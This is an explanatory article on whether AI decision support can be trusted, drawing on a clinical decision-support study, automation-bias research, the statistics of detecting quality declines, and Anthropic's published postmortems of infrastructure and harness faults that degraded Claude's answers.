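# Whether AI decision support can be trusted: faults across the system, over-reliance by its users, and methods of assurance

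## What decision support is, and what its correctness depends on

A decision support system gives a person information or a recommendation, while the person formally keeps the decision. Early hospital systems followed fixed rules to give advice such as a reminder to order a test or a warning that two drugs interact. Large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, now let doctors, engineers and members of the public describe almost any case in ordinary words and get advice on it. People increasingly act on such advice where an error can injure or kill. Whether they are right to do so depends on the model, the machinery and product code around it, and how they use the answer.

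AI Consult, used at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, is one such system. It runs inside the electronic medical record, sends the clinician's notes to a language model, and returns possible mistakes in diagnosis or treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared patient visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent physicians who read the records. Patients reported no significant difference in how they felt afterwards, and all but one of the authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the model. The study is still good evidence that an assistant can reduce errors in ordinary care. The account of how Penda built the tool is also useful because it shows that most of the work had little to do with the model.

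### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that suggests diagnoses. A 60-year-old man arrives with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. The doctor suspects a heart attack and plans to give drugs that stop blood from clotting. But a tear in the wall of the aorta (an aortic dissection) causes similar pain, and those drugs can kill a patient who has one. A nurse has recorded a much lower blood pressure in the man's left arm than in his right, which points to a tear. The doctor asks the assistant what the diagnosis might be.

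The question first passes through the harness, the product code around the model. The harness collects the notes, adds standing instructions called a system prompt, and determines which model to call and when. If it copies only one of the two blood pressures, no later step can recover the other. The timing of the call also matters. Penda at first planned to call the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but found that by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and were reluctant to take them back. AI Consult now runs whenever the clinician moves on from an important field in the record. In testing, engineers found that clicking to dismiss a red warning could trigger another call to the model, leading to a run of inappropriate warnings, and they fixed this by changing the trigger.

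The harness passes the text to the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. The engine splits the text into fragments. It then computes a probability for every fragment that might come next and picks one, often with some deliberate randomness, repeating these two steps until the answer is complete. Two runs on identical notes may therefore rank the torn aorta first in one and third in the other.

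The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which stay fixed while it is in use. The weights depend on the training data. If the texts about chest pain seldom mentioned the aorta, or contained false statements about it, the ranking may be less accurate. The probabilities also depend on the numerical code that multiplies and adds the weights, and on the chips that run it. The chips round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and two machines with no faults can give slightly different probabilities. A defective chip can return a wrong number with no error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

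The answer then passes back through the harness and the interface, which determine what the doctor sees. AI Consult shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, and a red pop-up that blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Penda had to tune the thresholds between the colours by hand, since clinicians who get too many red warnings may start to ignore them. In the hospital, the doctor might never read a correct suggestion to "consider aortic dissection" if it were behind a yellow bell. Finally, the doctor orders a scan or gives the drug, whether or not they have read the suggestion. The stack consists of the data, weights, chips, numerical code, inference engine, harness, interface and user.

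### Correct, reliable, trustworthy, trusted

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its makers require, under stated conditions, over a stated time or number of uses. One correct answer doesn't show that a system is reliable. An assistant that picked at random from ten common causes of chest pain would be right for some patients, but it would not be reliable. "97% accurate" is an incomplete claim about reliability because it leaves out the conditions and the period, which "right for 97% of adults with chest pain at this hospital over a year" includes.

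An assistant that applies a treatment guideline without error for years after specialists have withdrawn the guideline is perfectly reliable against its written requirement, but it is not trustworthy, because it doesn't deserve to be relied on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) recognises that a service can also fail because its specification describes the task badly. It also describes a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are too frequent or too severe. An assistant that errs once in a thousand cases may therefore be unfit for an emergency department if the case it gets wrong is always a torn aorta.

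Trustworthiness is a property of the system, but its users may trust it too little or too much. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have served them well. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

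Lee and See also separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice. The first version of AI Consult shows why one cannot be inferred from the other. Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases, rated 85 of the responses above neutral and found none unsafe, though 100 cases are too few to reveal much about rare harms. Clinicians nevertheless used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice. They may have distrusted it, but they also had to click a button and choose a topic to get any advice, and a busy clinician may skip those steps without having any opinion about the tool's quality.

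### What the multiplication gets right and wrong

Engineers have a simple model for a chain of parts. If every layer must work for the answer to be right, and the layers fail independently, then the reliability of the whole is the product of the layers' reliabilities:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Five layers that are each 99.9% reliable give an overall reliability of 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. At Penda's clinics, which record more than a thousand visits a day, that would mean about five faulty answers daily. For 99.9% overall, each layer would need to be about 99.98% reliable. One weak layer dominates the result, so four layers at 99.9% and one at 90% give just under 90%. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) uses a two-factor version, model quality times system integrity. The formula fairly expresses the point that a better model cannot make up for a broken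 data feed, but the paper offers no incident counts for the claim in its title.

The product can be too pessimistic, because many faults never lead to wrong advice. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fault (the cause, say a bug that drops the left-arm blood pressure) from an error (the incomplete notes inside the system) and a failure (wrong advice on the screen). The bug lies dormant for a patient whose notes contain only one reading. Even an active fault may leave the advice unchanged, as when a rounding difference moves the probability of a torn aorta from 0.62 to 0.61 and leaves it at the top of the list. If only one fault in ten reached the screen, the five faulty answers in a thousand would fall to one in two thousand. But Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking faults can conceal a gradual loss of protection. A hospital whose doctors quietly correct the assistant every day may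 not notice that the assistant is getting worse.

The other weak assumption is that failures are independent. If the five layers always failed together, for instance in a shared power cut, the chain would be 99.9% reliable, which is better than the product of the layers' reliabilities. Shared failures make a check less reliable than calculated. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the doctor catches nine errors in ten. A wrong answer then gets through in one case in 200. But if the doctor learned from the same outdated guideline that the harness puts in the prompt, both will be wrong about the same patients, and the doctor will catch far fewer errors than the calculation assumes.

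The claim to test against real cases is that every layer of the stack can have a fault that changes the answer a doctor acts on for some question, even when every other layer works as intended. This doesn't imply that every fault changes an answer, that a changed answer is wrong, or that a wrong answer harms the patient. One clear case per layer is enough to establish the claim. Anthropic's model Claude is such a case for the layers around the weights, because its answers got worse while its weights stayed the same. Estimating how often this happens requires counts of faults and of uses.

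### The doctor as the last check

The calculation with the nine errors in ten also assumed that a doctor checks just as well with an answer already on the screen. Psychologists had reasons to doubt this long before language models existed.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and aircraft. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the rest, which is mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a former expert may be a beginner by the time something goes wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. (Losing an ability through regular work with a machine's help is now called deskilling.) Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the process for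 them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A harder problem is that if the computer has the job because human judgement isn't good enough for it, the operator has no standard by which to judge the computer's decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task". The most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice.

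A doctor is better placed to check a machine's output than an operator watching a silent control panel, because the doctor examines the patient and can form an opinion before seeing that output. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly where the assistant outperforms its user, and assistants keep improving.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary for describing poor use of automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation. Disuse is neglect of it, and a common cause is false alarms, which occur because designers set alarm thresholds without considering how rare the condition is. If one patient in a thousand has a torn aorta, and an alarm catches every tear but also goes off for 1% of everyone else, about ten alarms in eleven are false. Abuse is automating a task without due regard for what happens to the people who still work on it.

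In the same years Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid despite available evidence that it is wrong. This bias produces errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the aid did not detect it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong recommendation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

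*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one of their experiments that measured both. Eighty students worked through 100 events in a simple flight simulation, half of them with an automatic aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They relied on the aid too much when it failed, even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was really 94%. An aid can still improve overall performance while making its users less likely to catch its mistakes. Over all 100 events, students with the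 aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, against 83.7 for those without it.

Errors similar to those students made in a simulator also occur in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments and found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Simple practice did not eliminate it.

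### What appropriate reliance means

Lee and See argue that users' trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do, and that it should vary with the system's capability. If a doctor trusts an assistant equally on chest pain and on rashes, when it is good at one and poor at the other, that trust may be calibrated on average but too low for the task the assistant does well and too high for the one it does poorly.

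Recent research focuses on how users behave in individual cases. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*). Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. They adopt the definition that people rely appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Agreeing with correct advice is not enough to show this ability, because a doctor may have reached the same diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

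*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out a problem with grading each decision by its result. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, someone who is unsure and follows the AI has acted sensibly, yet in the rare case where the AI is wrong, the definition counts the choice as over-reliance. The paper proposes asking instead whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what anyone could know at the time. This seems a fairer standard for judging a doctor's conduct, though results still matter for measuring the effect on patients.

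*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who uses all the available information to get the best expected result. This separates relying too much or too little from relying on the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose a doctor and an AI assistant disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases, the assistant is right in 70, and the record contains enough information to identify those 70. The rational decision-maker follows the assistant in those 70 cases and gets all 100 right. A doctor who also follows it 70 times, but in cases picked at random, gets 58 right on average (49 of the 70 followed and 9 of the other 30). That doctor's reliance level is appropriate, but following the assistant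 every time would have got 70 right.

Changes to the interface can easily make people follow advice more without helping them judge when to follow it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people AI advice on used-car prices and showed some of them whether the AI's assessment from photographs agreed with its assessment from the specifications. By design, the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. People still followed the advice more when they saw agreement, while seeing disagreement did not change their decisions.

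One remedy is to record the person's judgement before they see the machine's, then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this with ordinary advice and finds that the better choice depends on how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they take it. Fok and Weld see promise in answers that are easier to check than to find. For example, a person can confirm a marked path through a maze in seconds without solving the maze. In the studies they collected, explanations clearly helped people and AI together to beat either alone only in the five studies where the explanation allowed this kind of check. Much of medicine can't be checked so easily, but the torn aorta comes close. If an assistant suggests one and cites the difference in blood pressure between the two arms, the doctor can measure it again and use a scan to confirm or rule out the tear.

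## Six changes that made Claude's answers worse while its weights stayed the same

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users of Anthropic's model Claude began to complain that its answers had become worse. They were right both times, although the model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces the first decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the second to three changes in the harness of Claude Code, a product for programmers in which Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands. Many of the complaints came from programmers, but a hospital's AI assistant also depends on infrastructure and a harness.

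The table lists the changes. (A token is one of the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models.)

| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August 2025 | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
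| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 (the report gives both) | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning erased | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

### Wrong servers and stray characters

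The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because people send many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of getting at least one bad answer. These errors were not independent, because the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a long run of degraded answers while others got none.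 The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. A doctor would notice Thai letters in a drug recommendation more easily than a wrong digit in the dose, though Anthropic reported no case of a wrong dose.

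### How the compiler bug lost the most probable token

After the model has computed a probability for every possible next token, the inference engine discards the improbable ones to avoid nonsense. It ranks the tokens, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (typically 0.99 or 0.999), and picks one of those at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the engine should always pick the most probable token. Because the model is too large for one chip, the probabilities are spread over several chips, which have to coordinate to rank the tokens.

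Claude computed these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which are precise to two or three decimal digits. Part of the TPU works natively in 32-bit numbers, which are precise to about seven. To save time, the compiler, which translates the engine's code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token was dropped from consideration.

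As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6200, which rounds to 0.6211 in the 16-bit format. If one operation records 0.6211 as the highest probability, and another keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least that high, the second operation discards the most likely token.

Anthropic's engineers noticed in December 2024 that the engine occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch in precision and, believing this had fixed the cause, removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the engine used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. It sometimes returned completely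 wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). Whether a user got a good answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using Claude at that moment.

Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change on Opus 3 after users reported matching problems. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, which by then required little extra computation.

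Dropping the most probable token can reverse a piece of advice. Suppose that after the words "this patient should" the model gives "not" a probability of 95%. If the engine drops that token, it must choose from tokens that share the remaining 5%, most of which may begin the opposite recommendation. The model's probabilities were right, so a better model would not have helped. The workaround is also a real example of a danger that Avižienis and colleagues warned about, that masking a fault can conceal a loss of protection.

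### Three changes in the harness

Claude can reason through a problem in writing before it answers, and an "effort" setting controls how much. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible selector. The company later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". A hospital that buys an assistant with such a setting should expect most of its doctors to keep the supplier's default.

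The second change was meant to save computing. Claude can only use earlier reasoning that is still in the conversation history, so Claude Code normally sends that reasoning with each new request. Anthropic caches a processed copy of the conversation so that the next request takes less computing, but drops the copy after a period of inactivity. From 26 March, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, so that there was less to process again. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The bug probably also used up their allowances faster, because the altered conversation no longer matched the cached copy.

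That change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug went unnoticed partly because it only affected sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect, one of which suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause once they started looking. Anthropic later ran its AI review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

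The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told Claude to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect, and found a 3% drop on one test for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop is less likely to be chance because it appeared in both models, and removing the line had no downside.

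### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic is quick to notice when Claude fails to answer at all. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that requests to several models began to fail at 00:50 UTC on 22 September 2026 and that the company posted a notice at 00:57. By contrast, the routing fault of 2025 lasted 30 days before the first fix. A failed request returns an error that a program can count, whereas a worse answer leaves much the same record on the server as a good one. Such silent failures may be common. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as raising no alarm, but the sample is small and was chosen by one author, so it is weak evidence about the overall rate.

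Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small group first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these steps were not enough in 2025. The three faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody initially connected them with a routine server change made that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

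Claude also "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". In programming, a wrong token may produce code that does not run. Claude then reads the error message, corrects the code and passes the test, so the fault does not lower its score. When a doctor asks one question and acts on the answer, the assistant has no chance to correct a mistake. A benchmark that lets the model correct itself may therefore underestimate the harm the same fault would do in a clinic.

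Much the same thing happened in 2026. The three changes affected different groups of users on different dates. At first, neither the tests nor the staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a different build from the public one.

### How many questions it takes to detect a decline

Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on "noisy evaluations". The noise is easy to calculate. Suppose a model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and a change lowers this to 77%. By the usual convention, engineers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If the old and new versions answer separate sets of questions, each version needs

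n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

questions. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and d is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance, and in this case is 0.160 + 0.177 = 0.337. Since d² is 0.0009, each version needs about 2,900 questions.

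Because d is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions. If 0.8% of requests fail outright and the others are unaffected, accuracy falls from 80% to 79.36%, and engineers would need about 62,000 questions per version. The misrouted requests did get answers, so the real drop was probably smaller. If misrouting made only a tenth of their correct answers wrong, engineers would need about six million questions. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests failing outright, about 180 questions would have been enough, but only if someone had sent them during that hour and by the same route as the users' requests.

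These figures assume that the questions are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the true margin of error can be three times the naive one. A test would then need nine times as many questions for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which causes false alarms by making chance differences look real. Many published comparisons give no margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which presents a program for calculating one, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

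A paired test needs fewer questions because both versions answer the same ones. Most questions are easy enough for both versions or too hard for both, so they don't help show which is better. Suppose the two versions disagree on 100 questions out of 1,000, and the old one is right on 65 of those and the new one on 35, so the new version scores 3 points lower. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses produce 65 or more heads about twice in a thousand tries. Someone who compared only the two totals, as if they came from separate sets of questions, would conclude that chance produces such a drop about once in twenty tries. When the versions disagree on 10% of questions, a paired test needs about 870 questions to detect a 3-point drop, while an unpaired test needs about 2,900 per version.

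Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this method on open models that engineers had altered to make them cheaper to run. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of 0.3 points. They also reran one unaltered model, on the same and on different hardware and software, and found that 1.3 to 2.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong with no significant loss of accuracy. (The next section covers such differences between inference engines.) If harmless changes of this kind affect 2% of answers, a paired test for the 0.8% fault needs about 5,000 questions instead of 62,000. This reduction is smaller when the temperature is above zero, because random choice makes the two versions disagree more often. Engineers can then ask each question several times. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead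 of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A targeted test can need far fewer answers still, if engineers know what to look for. Suppose a fault puts Thai letters into 0.8% of English answers and a healthy system never does. A program that searches for such letters then has an 80% chance of finding one within about 200 answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general check for sampling faults. The check runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random numbers, so that more than 98% of tokens should match, and measures how far the others deviate. On one small model, it needed only modest samples of text to detect a simulated bug that chose 1% of tokens without regard to the model's probabilities. On a larger model, it missed the subtlest version of the bug when it also had to allow for harmless differences between kinds of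 chip.

Customers who can see only the answers can also use the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which looks for prompts on which the two most probable first tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so the first token of the answer stops varying. The method needs only five such prompts, each sent three times. It works well for a change that affects every request, but 15 requests would have only about an 11% chance of encountering a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. It also detects improvements as readily as declines, so a customer still needs to test the quality of the answers before deciding how to respond to an alarm.

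### Remedies and complaints

In September 2025 Anthropic promised tests that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and continuous tests on the servers that users reach. It added a check for unexpected characters, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. In April 2026 it promised to have more staff use the public build of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for changes that might make Claude less capable. Each set of measures addressed the faults that preceded it. The principle of testing what users get applied to both the servers and the harness, but the first set mostly concerned the servers, and the next three problems arose in the harness, in a build that many staff were not using.

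Users objected more to the delay than to the faults. In 2025 Anthropic reported the faults fairly quickly once it had found the causes. *Model output quality* (2025), its page of public notices, described two faults on 9 September and announced on 12 September that the company had dealt with all the causes it had found. The full report followed on 17 September. But the 9 September notice called the routing fault resolved, while the report says the repair was not finished on Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September and was still under way on Bedrock.

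Users reacted more angrily in 2026. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first statements implied that nothing was wrong, and that executives then explained that some changes were meant to reduce waiting and token use. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, told *Forbes* that his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. That is far more than the 3% in Anthropic's report, but the 3% was the effect of the length limit alone, and Nolan doesn't describe how the 47% was measured. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need warnings during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks afterwards. The word "silence" in its title fits the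 caching bug but is too strong for the change in effort, which Anthropic had announced.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save money. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has always denied lowering quality on purpose. The suspicion has some basis, since two of the three changes were meant to reduce waiting or cost. The company says it knowingly accepted slightly worse results at medium effort, but nobody would have wanted the caching bug, which made sessions more expensive to run.

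### What the disclosures are worth

Six published faults in eight months show that Anthropic's checks could not guarantee steady answer quality. They don't show that Claude was less reliable than its competitors, because a company that doesn't publish its faults may have had just as many. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming product, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

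Outside monitoring suggests that many changes go unannounced. Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 commercial model services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. They could match only one directly to a provider's public record of changes, where the provider had replaced the model with an entirely different one. An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Neither study shows that the answers got worse. A hospital that chose its supplier by counting published faults would favour the suppliers that publish least and give the others a reason to stop publishing.

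Disclosure also allows people to check a company's claims against their own records. The software developer Simon Willison concluded from the April report that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", which he attributed to the harness and not the models (Willison, 2026). Stella Laurenzo had already examined 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude was reasoning less and editing code before it had read enough of it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, those symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic later identified, though the report doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. A hospital that keeps its assistant's answers could do a similar audit without waiting for the supplier.

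Justified trust requires this kind of openness, but a system whose errors can injure people needs more. Both reports came out after the harm. The first gives the percentage of requests that went to the wrong servers, and the second gives no percentages. Neither estimates how many answers were wrong, which a hospital would need to know to calculate reliability. The hospital would also need notice before any change to the model, engine, settings or prompt takes effect, with time to run its own paired test and update the safety argument for using the assistant. One user quoted by InfoQ asked for less: "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed."

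## One model on different software and on faulty chips

A hospital that keeps its model, settings and system prompt unchanged can still get different answers to the same question. Two inference engines that run the same weights may sum numbers in a different order, or one may insert unrequested text into the prompt. A defective chip may also change the answer. These causes differ greatly in how often they change an answer and how easily an engineer can remove them.

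### Why the order of addition matters

Because a computer rounds after every step, its sums depend slightly on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, both orders give 1.0043.

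A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each of its internal numbers. GPUs, the graphics chips that run most language models, split such a sum into parts, compute the parts at the same time and combine the results. The split depends on the code, the kind of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. An answer can therefore change with the load on the server even when nothing is broken. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers.

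The engine has to choose a single token, so even tiny rounding differences can change which one it picks. In one run recorded by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers continued with different words, and the rest of each answer built on that choice.

Yuan and colleagues gave 500 maths problems to a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) on twelve set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, the text diverged at some point on more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. Most of the divergent texts evidently still reached the same result, because the share of correct answers varied much less, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across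 the set-ups. On a set of competition problems the standard deviation was nine points, but that set has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points.

### One model on six engines

Hugging Face's Transformers library is a common reference for how an open model should behave, but it is slow. In one test, it produced 12 tokens a second from a model with 30 billion weights, while the SGLang engine produced 137 on the same GPU, so anyone serving such a model to many users has a strong reason to choose a faster engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared Transformers with five faster engines. They ran five open models, kept the weights and the chip the same, sent one request at a time and always took the most probable token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems.

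| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47 | 90.83 | 91.74 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 90.45 | 91.74 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 90.45 | 91.79 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 90.75 | 91.81 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 90.45 | 91.74 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 90.47 | 91.72 |
| Highest minus lowest | 16.60 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The 16.6-point gap for the DeepSeek model came mostly from Ollama's default settings. Ollama inserted a start-of-text marker into prompts that the researchers had already formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared, but a model working through a maths problem has to repeat numbers. Removing this penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. LMDeploy also inserted a start marker, and would have scored 78.24 without it, the same as llama.cpp and SGLang.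 The four engines without these defaults were within 0.23 points of each other, which is three problems out of 1,319.

Engineers can correct such defaults at no cost, but they may not know about them. A repetition penalty might also harm medical advice, because a careful answer may need to name the same drug several times.

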